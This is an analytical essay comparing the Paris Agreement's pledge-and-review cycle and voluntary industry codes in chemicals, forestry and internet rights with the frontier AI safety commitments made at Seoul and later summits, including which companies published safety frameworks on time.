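In *An experimental investigation into "pledge and review" in climate negotiations* (2016), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the review step in a laboratory game that volunteers played in groups. Each group chose a collective target, then each player pledged a contribution to a shared good and decided how much to actually contribute. Only some groups went through a review process. Review led groups to set higher targets and players to pledge more, but it had little effect on how much they contributed.

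If governments behave in the same way, repeated review will produce more impressive documents without changing emissions much. But the players had no voters, industries or courts, and nothing they did made the next contribution cheaper. The experiment tested peer pressure among the players, so it provides little evidence about domestic lobbies or catalytic cooperation.

In survey experiments on the Paris Agreement with national samples of Americans, published in 2022, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found that criticism from foreign countries increased public support for complying. The effect was larger for a country that had partly complied than for one that had done nothing, and a government could weaken it by defending its record. Democrats responded more than Republicans did. Several other things would still have to happen before public support for compliance led to a stricter target.

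### Three rounds of pledges

Countries made their first pledges around 2015, revised them around the 2021 Glasgow conference, and were due to submit new targets for 2035 by February 2025. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that 95 percent of countries missed that deadline.

Most of them eventually submitted a pledge. By the end of September 2025, 64 parties had done so. The count was 113 on 9 November, just as that year's climate conference began, according to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025), and 167 by 18 November 2026. The second round was also slow. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) counted 180 parties with new or updated pledges by September 2023, almost two years after Glasgow. Parties seem to fulfil the duty to submit a pledge, but the deadline has little effect on when they do it.

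The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), in its annual *Emissions Gap Report*, and Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, regularly estimate how much warming the pledges imply. The table gives their projections of warming this century, in degrees Celsius above pre-industrial levels.

| Year of estimate | UNEP, if countries keep their pledges | UNEP, current policies | Climate Action Tracker, if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | Climate Action Tracker, current policies |
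|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2026 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

(The 2021 and 2024 estimates from Climate Action Tracker used 2030 targets only.)

Projected warming was considerably higher when governments adopted the treaty, at 3 to 3.5°C according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). Stiell (2026), the head of the UN climate secretariat, says in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that without UN-led cooperation the world would be heading for "well over" 4°C.

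The projections have barely changed since 2021, even though countries have completed another round of pledges. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, concludes that collective action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", with advances in some countries offsetting retreats in others. It names the United States, Canada and New Zealand as rolling back their policies.

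The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) provides perhaps the clearest test of the ratchet, because it converts each round of pledges into a yearly rate of change in carbon dioxide emissions from energy. The first pledges implied growth of 0.6 percent a year, compared with actual growth of about 1.1 percent a year since 2010. The Glasgow pledges implied a fall of about 1 percent a year until 2030. The third and latest round implies growth of 0.4 percent a year until 2035, or a fall of 0.3 percent a year if countries also meet their conditional targets. The pledges thus became much stricter in the second round, then looser in the third.

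Part of that loosening comes from the American withdrawal. The United States began leaving the agreement for the second time in January 2025, and its exit took effect a year later. The IEA therefore treats the American pledges of 2021 and 2024 as abandoned. Under Article 4.3, each party's new pledge should go further than its last, but this rule does not apply to countries that leave, so the combined pledges can weaken even if every remaining party complies.

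Some countries tightened their pledges. The IEA found that advanced economies' new pledges imply energy emissions falling by 5.5 percent a year. Nigeria replaced a target measured against projected growth with an absolute cut of 32.2 percent from 2018 levels by 2035. Among the 64 parties that had submitted new pledges by September 2025, the share with targets covering the whole economy rose from 81 to 89 percent.

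The same group's totals are less encouraging. Their new pledges would put their combined emissions in 2035 about 17 percent below 2019 levels and 6 percent below what they had already promised for 2030. The pledged cuts would therefore continue at about the same pace after 2030 as before it, roughly one percent of 2019 emissions a year.

In the same group, 88 percent said that the first stocktake had informed their new pledge. Governments agreed at that stocktake to move away from fossil fuels, but Tandon and Keating note that only a third of the new plans submitted by the end of September expressed support for doing so.

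### Why the figures disagree

UNEP's headline projections are levels that warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker gives the middle of its range, so UNEP would report a higher number for the same emissions. The two also treat weak targets differently. If a country's target allows more emissions than its current policies are expected to produce, Climate Action Tracker uses the policy figure instead. Its "targets" estimate can therefore fall when cheaper solar power lowers a country's expected emissions, even if the country's pledge has not changed.

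Even counting pledges is difficult. In autumn 2025 the UN climate secretariat had received new pledges covering about 30 percent of global emissions, while UNEP reported 63 percent. UNEP included targets that governments had announced but not yet submitted, such as those of China and the European Union.

The UN's estimates of the total cut vary for similar reasons. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, gives the secretariat's latest figure as a 6 percent cut by 2035, down from 10 percent a year before. The earlier estimate included the United States and used modelling to estimate pledges that countries had not yet submitted. UNEP had estimated a cut of 11 to 15 percent a week earlier, but it measured from 2025, when emissions were higher than in 2019, the base year for the secretariat's 60 percent benchmark.

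The benchmark for judging pledges can also change. In October 2026 UNEP concluded that the world could no longer hold warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot, and it began to measure pledges against a path that peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling. UNEP's summary, in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the gap between pledges and that path in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the previous year's 1.5°C path. The difference of 9 billion tonnes reflects lost opportunity, but a reader who compared only the headline gaps could mistake it for progress.

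The pledges still fall far short of the new path. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions would have to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, three to four times as much as countries have promised.

### How much the pledges achieved

New pledges may account for only a small part of a change in projected warming. Between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, the projection fell by 0.3°C. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of that to changes in its methods and 0.2°C to new policies and pledges together, and it expected the American withdrawal to cancel 0.1°C. That leaves a net reduction of about 0.1°C from what governments did in a year when many published new targets. In 2026 the projection rose to 2.6°C, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports.

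Climate Action Tracker's figures need the same care, because it attributes most of the rise in its current-policies estimate, from 2.6 to 2.7°C, to updated data and refined projections. The small improvement in 2025 and the small setback in 2026 are therefore both weak evidence about what governments did, and the flat trend over five years is better evidence.

The new pledges did not change the gap UNEP projects for 2030. No member of the G20, the group of the largest economies, strengthened its 2030 target. The 2035 gap narrowed by 4 to 6 billion tonnes, depending on which pledges UNEP counted.

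Cheaper technology explains some of the progress. UNEP projected in 2025 that China's emissions would peak that year because renewable electricity was growing faster than demand for power. Tandon and Keating point out that Turkey and Russia are on course to cut emissions faster than they pledged, so their pledges have no depth by the definition used here. Britain and Canada are on course to miss their pledges.

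The fall in projected warming since 2015 is much larger, and its causes are harder to separate. Stiell credits international cooperation, though he runs the institution that organises it, and UNEP calls the agreement "pivotal". But solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, so a projection made in 2015 would probably have been too high even without the treaty. Hale's supporters could answer that subsidies and targets helped make those technologies cheap, and UNEP does find evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. However, the warming projections cannot show how many of those policies governments adopted because of the Paris cycle.

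The record fits a modest version of the ratchet. Review and deadlines got nearly every country to submit a new document, and the first round of revisions made pledges stricter, but the next round, after a major emitter had left, did not. This roughly matches the results of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, except that under the Paris Agreement even the promises had stopped growing by the third round.

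### What AI pledges have and lack

The Seoul commitments resemble the first step of the Paris cycle, but the text did not set up a second round.

| Part of the Paris cycle | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| Self-set targets | Present: Seoul signatories choose their own risk thresholds |
| Deadline for the first pledge | Present: the summit in France in February 2025 |
| Each pledge to exceed the last | Absent from the Seoul text |
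| New pledges every five years | Absent: companies revise their frameworks when they choose |
| Regular reports on progress | Partial: companies publish frameworks and some test results in their own formats, and the G7 runs a voluntary reporting system |
| Expert review of each report | Partial: outside groups compare the frameworks on their own initiative |
| Questioning by other parties | Absent from the Seoul text |
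| Shared goal and global stocktake | Mostly absent: the *International AI Safety Report* reviews the evidence, but nobody adds up the pledges against an agreed limit |
| Notice before leaving | Absent: a company can drop its pledge at once |

Organisers could easily add some of the missing parts. They could set a date for each new round, agree on a common format for reports, and ask every company to explain publicly how its latest framework differs from the previous one. None of this would require a company to reveal trade secrets or accept a particular threshold.

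A rule against backsliding would be harder to apply to AI safety frameworks than to emission targets. Article 4.3 is vague, but outsiders can at least compare two emission targets in tonnes. Safety frameworks have no common unit, and one revision can tighten some parts and loosen others. People could then reasonably disagree about whether the new framework "represents a progression", and the company would be the first to publish its view.

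The economic pressures differ too. If one developer publishes a good test for dangerous capabilities, others can use it at little cost, so testing could spread in the way Hale describes. But holding back a dangerous model doesn't get cheaper as more companies do it.

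## What happened to voluntary codes in chemicals, forestry and internet rights

Voluntary codes in other industries are much older than any AI pledge, and several have been revised more than once. The best known include Responsible Care in the chemical industry, the rival labels for timber from well-managed forests, and the Global Network Initiative, whose member companies promise to protect internet users from government censorship and surveillance. The written terms of all of these became stricter, but it is much less clear that companies behaved better as a result.

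### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived near a plant, so even careful companies had reason to worry about careless rivals. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that people thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

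Canadian chemical companies drew up the first version of Responsible Care. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices on subjects such as emergency planning, worker safety and waste.

The codes specified what a company should have in place, but not how much it should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron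 fist". The Seoul commitments leave AI companies similar freedom.

### Who joins a weak code

A code with easy terms and no checks can appeal most to the companies with the most to hide, because they gain the most from looking respectable. Economists call this adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses it alongside moral hazard, the temptation to join and then not do what the code requires.

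In a hypothetical industry with one clean company and one dirty one, membership of a voluntary code costs 3 units a year. The clean company already has a good name, so the badge is worth only 2 units to it and it stays out. The badge is worth 8 units to the dirty company, which joins. The association then sends in auditors, and the dirty company would have to spend 7 units on cleaning up to pass. It would lose 2 units by staying, so it leaves. Customers can now trust the badge. If that raises the badge's value to the clean company from 2 units to 5, the clean company joins. If it also raises the value to the dirty company from 8 units to 11, the dirty company cleans up and rejoins.

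King and Lenox looked for this pattern in the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The number of these companies in Responsible Care rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 by 1996, and participating companies owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated each plant's normal yearly emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and counted the plant as dirty if it emitted more.

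Members were larger and better known than non-members, and more of their business was in chemicals, as one would expect of companies that depended heavily on the industry's reputation. They were also dirtier than other companies in the same branch, and they tended to work in dirtier branches.

This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it appears. The membership was already dirty when the association adopted the code. The association enrolled all its existing members, many of whom had presumably joined years earlier for its lobbying. King and Lenox also found no sign of dirty companies rushing to join after 1990, or of clean ones leaving.

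### Pollution and accidents

King and Lenox also tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. Their main comparison suggested that members improved more slowly. When they instead looked at how companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this test was weak because few companies had done either. Neither comparison gave any sign that membership helped.

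The industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have done more good outside its membership, by drawing campaigners' attention to companies that had not joined. They also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

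In any such comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of a code from the effect of the kind of company that joins it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by applying instrumental variables to data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. This technique uses something that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on the plant under study. An earlier draft of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, but it would not in itself lead Dow to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana then pollute more or less than similar plants elsewhere, membership is the likely reason.

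Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so a member's plant was nearly four years behind. The exact size of the effect is doubtful. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants, also found that members were no cleaner than non-members, but they were dirtier in only some of its tests. The method also assumes that a company does not transfer cleaner technology between its plants, although the draft describes statistical checks on this.

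The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66. Even at the lower estimate, the savings were $180 million a year.

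Both findings could be true. An explosion is very expensive for the company and puts the whole industry in the news, while routine emissions attract much less attention. A code without penalties may work best when companies already want the result and mainly need to learn how to get it. For AI developers, preventing the theft of their models is probably such a goal, but delaying a profitable release is not.

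### Outside auditors for chemical plants

By 2002, Responsible Care had lost much of its depth, though nobody had weakened its text. Phillips, who managed the programme, wrote in 2006 that 87 percent of it went beyond the law in 1988 but only 25 percent did in 2002, because regulation had caught up (B rose while P stayed roughly the same). The percentages come from the programme's own staff and don't measure how demanding each requirement was, but the drop is large.

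Phillips also attributes the reform to performance levelling off in some areas, the programme's poor fit with the way companies ran their business, and outside calls for independent oversight. Academic criticism seems to have contributed too. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry at first resisted his findings with Lenox, then changed the programme's leadership and brought in outside checks. King has an interest in crediting his own research, but the programme's head said at the time that the association was taking the research and other criticism into account, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

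The association's board approved the changes in mid-2002, according to Bulk Transporter's *ACC board authorizes Responsible Care changes* (2002). Each member now had to run a formal management system, publish performance figures, and have an outside auditor certify its headquarters and some of its plants. Members could previously volunteer for a peer review, and more than 60 percent had. Compulsory certification was far more contentious. Phillips reports that opponents worried about the cost during a downturn and feared that an ethical commitment would turn into paperwork. Some argued that nobody had shown that management systems improved performance.

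Later studies largely support that last objection. Certification became mandatory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small improvement. King was more hopeful, writing that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the article he cites appeared in 2005, too early to measure the effect of mandatory certification.

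The results may have been disappointing because auditors checked whether a company had a working system for setting and pursuing goals, not whether those goals were ambitious. AI companies have begun to collect certificates of this kind. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that an outside auditor had certified it under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate is evidence of orderly management but weak evidence that a particular model is safe to release. The auditors under the White House accord of September 2026 will also have to choose between examining a company's procedures and examining its models.

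King and Lenox had proposed penalties from well-informed outsiders, a stronger measure than an audit. They pointed to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Nuclear companies also had less reason to cheat, since there were few of them and regulation limited competition. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely.

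The chemical association has kept adding requirements. Cy Sharp, who manages certification at an auditing firm, explains in Chemical Processing's *A New, More Sustainable Responsible Care Process* (2023) that formerly optional sustainability measures were becoming compulsory. Companies in nearly 70 economies now follow some version of the programme, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*.

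The association's own figures are favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members are three times as safe as the chemical business overall. This raw comparison cannot separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joins. The council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that, relative to output, members have cut emissions of sulphur oxides by 39 percent and hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017.

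### Two labels for timber

Campaigners started forestry's voluntary code, whereas chemical companies wrote their own. After governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, leading environmental groups turned to labels for wood products (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*). In 1993 they and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Its rules cover issues including biodiversity, workers' welfare and indigenous peoples' rights. From the start, an outside certifier had to inspect a forest before its owner could use the label. Environmental, social and business members vote in separate chambers with equal weight, so timber companies cannot rewrite the rules by themselves.

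The American timber industry's trade association responded with its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), in the mid-1990s. Like the chemical association, it made participation a condition of membership. The early rules left much to each company's discretion, and companies reported on themselves. Forest owners in Sweden also backed a competitor to the FSC, and *Sustainable forestry in Sweden* (2005) compares the two schemes.

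Competition between two labels can make their rules stricter or looser. If buyers cannot tell the labels apart, forest owners will choose the cheaper one, and the strict scheme must relax its rules or lose members. If important buyers insist on the stricter label, the weaker scheme has to tighten its rules or its members will lose those customers.

After a campaign by the Rainforest Action Network, the American retailer Home Depot announced in 1999 that it would give preference to certified wood. Its competitor Lowe's adopted a similar policy in 2000. LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings, gave credit for wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) but not for wood certified under the American timber industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). In 2001 the Meridian Institute, which mediates public policy disputes, published a detailed comparison of the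 two schemes at the request of FSC, SFI and Home Depot.

During these years, SFI introduced optional outside audits, then required them of companies that wanted to use its label. By 2007 it was independent of the trade association, and its board was divided equally among environmental, social and economic interests, much like the FSC's chambers.

Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom explain such changes in *Governing Through Markets* (2004) as the result of a contest for support. Campaigners pressed companies near the end of the supply chain, because a well-known retailer is easier to embarrass than a sawmill, and the retailers then pressed their suppliers. Christine Overdevest, in a 2010 article on the American schemes, emphasised the role of public comparison. Critics showed point by point where SFI fell short of the FSC, which made it hard for the industry to present the two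 as equivalent, and SFI closed some of the gaps.

The contest also affected the stricter scheme, the FSC, which in the late 1990s began to allow its label on products in which only part of the wood came from certified forests. Paper mills could hardly have taken part otherwise, because they mix fibre from many sources. The change brought in far more business, but buyers could no longer assume that everything in a labelled product came from a certified forest.

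Whether the rules of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) converged depends on how one measures strictness. In *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'*, Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2020) distinguish how many issues the rules cover, how precisely they prescribe what to do, and what level of performance they require. Both schemes became more prescriptive, but the FSC's rules changed more, and the SFI fell further behind on that measure.

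Judge-Lord and colleagues also found that the FSC's new requirements were more likely to impose costs on companies, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. For instance, training loggers can pay for itself by reducing injuries and wasted timber, but leaving valuable trees beside a stream usually can't. SFI's changes therefore probably added less depth than the FSC's.

Pressure from buyers can also weaken. In 2016, after years of lobbying by the timber industry, the organisation behind LEED created a way for SFI wood to also earn credit. This gave builders seeking the credit less reason to pay for FSC wood, and SFI less reason to match the FSC's rules. SFI has still kept revising its standards, adding objectives on climate change and wildfire in 2022.

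### Results in the forest

There is less evidence about how the labels affected forests. *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (Kadam, 2022) found that both schemes were associated with better environmental outcomes, with some limitations. But owners who already look after their land can probably get certified at little cost, so this association may largely reflect which owners apply.

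Comparisons of similar forests with and without certificates have given mixed results. Allen Blackman and colleagues found in 2018 that FSC certification had no significant effect on deforestation in Mexico. That same year, Laura Villalobos and colleagues found little sign that certification had reduced forest degradation in Sweden. But Daniela Miteva and colleagues found in 2015 that certified logging areas in Indonesian Borneo lost less forest than comparable uncertified ones.

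Critics have also questioned how well certifiers enforce the rules. Forest owners choose and pay their own certifiers, who compete for clients, and an owner may prefer a lenient one. The FSC can exclude lax certifiers, but only if it detects them. Greenpeace International, which had helped found the FSC, left in 2018 despite the scheme's strict rules, complaining that it did not protect forests consistently, especially in countries with weak government.

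Private labels were also only one influence on forest owners. *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (Overdevest and Zeitlin, 2012) analyses the forest sector as a set of interacting schemes, including both the labels and the European Union's measures against illegal logging. This makes it harder to credit any change in the forest to one scheme's rules.

### The Global Network Initiative

In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison, partly on the basis of account information Yahoo had given the authorities. Around the same time, Microsoft took down a Chinese journalist's blog and Google opened a censored version of its search engine in China. American legislators publicly questioned the companies and proposed a law to restrict such cooperation, which gave the companies another reason to act before it could pass. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo held two years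 of talks with human rights groups, investors and academics, and together they launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in October 2008.

Companies that join promise to consider users' rights before entering a country or launching a product. When a government demands that they remove material or hand over data, they also promise to interpret the demand narrowly, ask for it in writing and consider challenging it if it appears unlawful. They do not promise to defy local law. Amnesty International took part in the negotiations but declined to join because it considered the terms too weak.

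GNI's founders planned its main tightening from the start. Companies would first have time to set up internal procedures. Outside assessors would then check that the procedures existed and, in a later phase, examine how each company had handled real government demands. GNI kept to this order, reporting on the founding companies' procedures by 2012 and on actual cases in January 2014. Responsible Care had no such timetable, and its members went more than a decade without compulsory outside checks.

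A company being assessed chooses a GNI-accredited assessor, who interviews staff, reads internal documents, reviews a selection of cases and reports to GNI's board. Companies hold half the board's seats, and civil-society groups, investors and academics hold most of the rest. The board decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the principles and is improving over time, but the public sees only a summary.

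In the three rounds of results GNI had published by 2020, the board decided in every company's favour. That could mean the companies are conscientious or that good faith is an easy standard to meet. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the full reports are confidential.

The assessments also missed the US National Security Agency's collection of data from internet companies, including all three that founded GNI. Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, leaked documents about it in June 2013. American law prevented the companies from discussing secret surveillance orders, even with their assessors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had belonged to GNI from the beginning, resigned that October. It said it could no longer sign joint statements when the companies could not tell it what the government had required of them.

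GNI acknowledged the problem when it published the 2014 results, and it pressed governments to let companies disclose more. Better assessors or stricter principles would not have solved the problem, because the law limited what companies could disclose. Assessors of an AI company that does classified work for a government could face the same obstacle.

GNI's membership grew slowly. In 2010 Senator Dick Durbin wrote to about 30 technology companies about their human rights policies and urged them to join, with little immediate success. Facebook joined in 2013. Seven telecommunications companies, including Vodafone, Orange and Telefónica, followed in 2017, and GNI updated its guidelines that year to account for companies that run networks under government licences. Some of the seven had begun to work together on human rights after Egypt's government ordered networks to shut down during the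 2011 protests.

This history resembles a deep-then-broad process and had the usual drawback that, for the first several years, the great majority of the world's internet and telephone companies had promised nothing.

Nobody has established whether GNI membership changes how companies respond to governments. Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on their published policies, has found that GNI members tend to score higher than other companies on human rights management. But companies that already take these rights seriously are more likely to join, and a published policy is weak evidence of how a company responds when the police ask for a user's messages.

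### What surviving codes can show

| | Responsible Care | FSC | SFI | Global Network Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting terms | Self-set targets and self-assessment | Detailed rules with outside inspection | Flexible rules and self-reporting | Shared principles, with outside assessment planned |
| Main tightening | Compulsory certification from 2005 | More prescriptive rules, often costly to companies | Outside audits and an independent board | Assessment of real cases, reported in 2014 |
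| Trigger | Law catching up, critical research and calls for oversight | Revision by members, with companies in a minority | Comparison with the FSC by campaigners and buyers | The founders' timetable |
| Who checks | Outside auditors | Certifiers whom forest owners pay | Certifiers whom companies pay | Accredited assessors, then a board on which companies hold half the seats |
| Measured effect | Before certification, fewer accidents but no less pollution; no detectable effect from certification | Mixed | Positive association, with little evidence of cause | None measured |

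The table includes only well-known codes that are still running, so it is weak evidence that voluntary codes tend to tighten. Codes that companies quietly abandon after a few years leave few documents and no long series of data, so researchers seldom study them.

The distortion could be large. Suppose industries start 20 codes and tighten 5 of them. All 5 survive, but companies abandon 12 of the other 15. A researcher who looks only at the 8 survivors will find that 63 percent became stricter, when 25 percent of all the codes did.

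Selection can also work the other way, because researchers are drawn to codes they suspect are shams. Jorge Rivera and colleagues, for example, studied an environmental programme run by the American ski industry and found that members performed no better than other resorts. Such studies help correct an overly favourable view of what codes achieve, but they provide little evidence of how often weak codes become stronger.

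The codes are also not independent of one another. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop note that other industries modelled programmes on Responsible Care, and the timber association also made its scheme a condition of membership. SFI then borrowed heavily from the FSC. Because the codes share designs, and sometimes critics, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent codes would.

These cases still show two ways a voluntary code can develop. A self-policed code can add outside auditors, as two of these did. It can also become stricter on paper with no detectable change in conduct. But they are not a basis for estimating how likely a given AI pledge is to follow either course.

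These cases also suggest where to look for pressure to tighten a code. The industry-run codes tightened after outsiders with some leverage found fault with them, while the FSC and GNI gave outsiders votes from the start. The outsiders also needed information. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members only because American law required every sizeable plant to report its toxic emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

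## AI summits and the G7 reporting system as a form of review

Governments have had their best chance to put outside pressure on AI companies at international summits, first at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The G7 also has a system through which companies report on their own practices. Either the summits or the reporting system could in principle give AI pledges a regular review like the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle.

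### Four summits

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government encouraged frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies, according to AI Standards Hub's *Reports, resolutions, and position papers*. PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next* (2024) reports that leading companies agreed at the summit, in November 2023, that governments should have a role in testing their models. The governments present, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

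Governments asked far more of companies at Seoul six months later, and the companies promised safety frameworks and risk thresholds. All seven companies that had made the White House commitments signed at Seoul too. The UK government's text lists "current best practices" for signatories to follow, which repeat the White House promises almost item by item. It contains no account of whether the seven had kept those promises.

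France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public benefits. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, writes that the emphasis on AI's promise disappointed some civil society groups and left the future of the Seoul commitments uncertain. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In their declaration, governments praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but they did not say which companies had kept them, although the safety frameworks were due that week. They also set none of the shared risk thresholds promised at Seoul.

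At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies made new commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both may be useful, but neither builds on the thresholds companies promised at Seoul. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

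The governments that refused to sign changed from summit to summit. China signed at Bletchley, declined at Seoul and signed again at Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom both refused at Paris. British officials complained that the declaration lacked practical detail and did not cover national security adequately. All three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The number of governments signing grew from about 30 at Bletchley to about 60 at Paris and more than 80 at New Delhi, while the texts became less demanding for frontier developers.

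The way governments organise the summits may explain much of this. Each host chooses the theme, and no permanent staff follow up on unfinished work from one summit to the next. A host also has little to gain from using its own summit to check pledges that another country collected. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the series as becoming more structured and notes recommendations to make it more permanent. Even with a fixed date for the next summit, though, governments would review the old pledges only if somebody put them on the agenda.

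### Who met the Seoul deadline

Most of the Seoul promises have no deadline, but signatories were to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The sixteen original signatories divide as follows.

| What the company did | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework in time | 9 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
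| Published a draft in time and a final version in August 2025 | 1 | xAI |
| Had published nothing by November 2025 | 6 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Four more companies had joined by the time of the summit. Of these, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but 01.ai and MiniMax did not. This agrees with *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published nothing.

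Compliance looks worse under a stricter count. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked whether each company had done everything the pledge required, such as setting thresholds, and found that ten of the original sixteen had not. According to ITU, the group's tracker showed six companies complying fully, four complying partially and six falling short. Meta and xAI had published documents, but The Midas Project judged them incomplete.

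The deadline seems to have led some companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic, Google, Naver and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023 or 2024. The other six companies that met the deadline, at least with a draft, all published in February 2025, several within days of the summit. Some might have written a framework eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the deadline. The deadline therefore raised P, as defined earlier, for perhaps six of the sixteen companies.

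The deadline seems to have stopped influencing companies once it passed. None of the six companies that missed it had caught up nine months later. Even xAI, which had said in its draft that it would finish within three months, took six months.

Some of the six companies had a partial excuse. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, and IBM and Samsung could argue that they build none. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. But a company without a frontier model could have said so in one page, and Mistral and Zhipu were competing to build highly capable models.

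The companies that published nothing faced no official penalty. In July 2025 a member of the British Parliament asked what the government was doing to make signatories honour their commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was discussing frameworks with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Clark neither named the companies that had missed the deadline nor set a new one.

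Another question concerned Google, which had met the deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing its safety documentation at the same time, and a group of British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its transparency promises, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) shows that Clark, when asked to assess Google's compliance, repeated the earlier answer and welcomed the company's newest framework.

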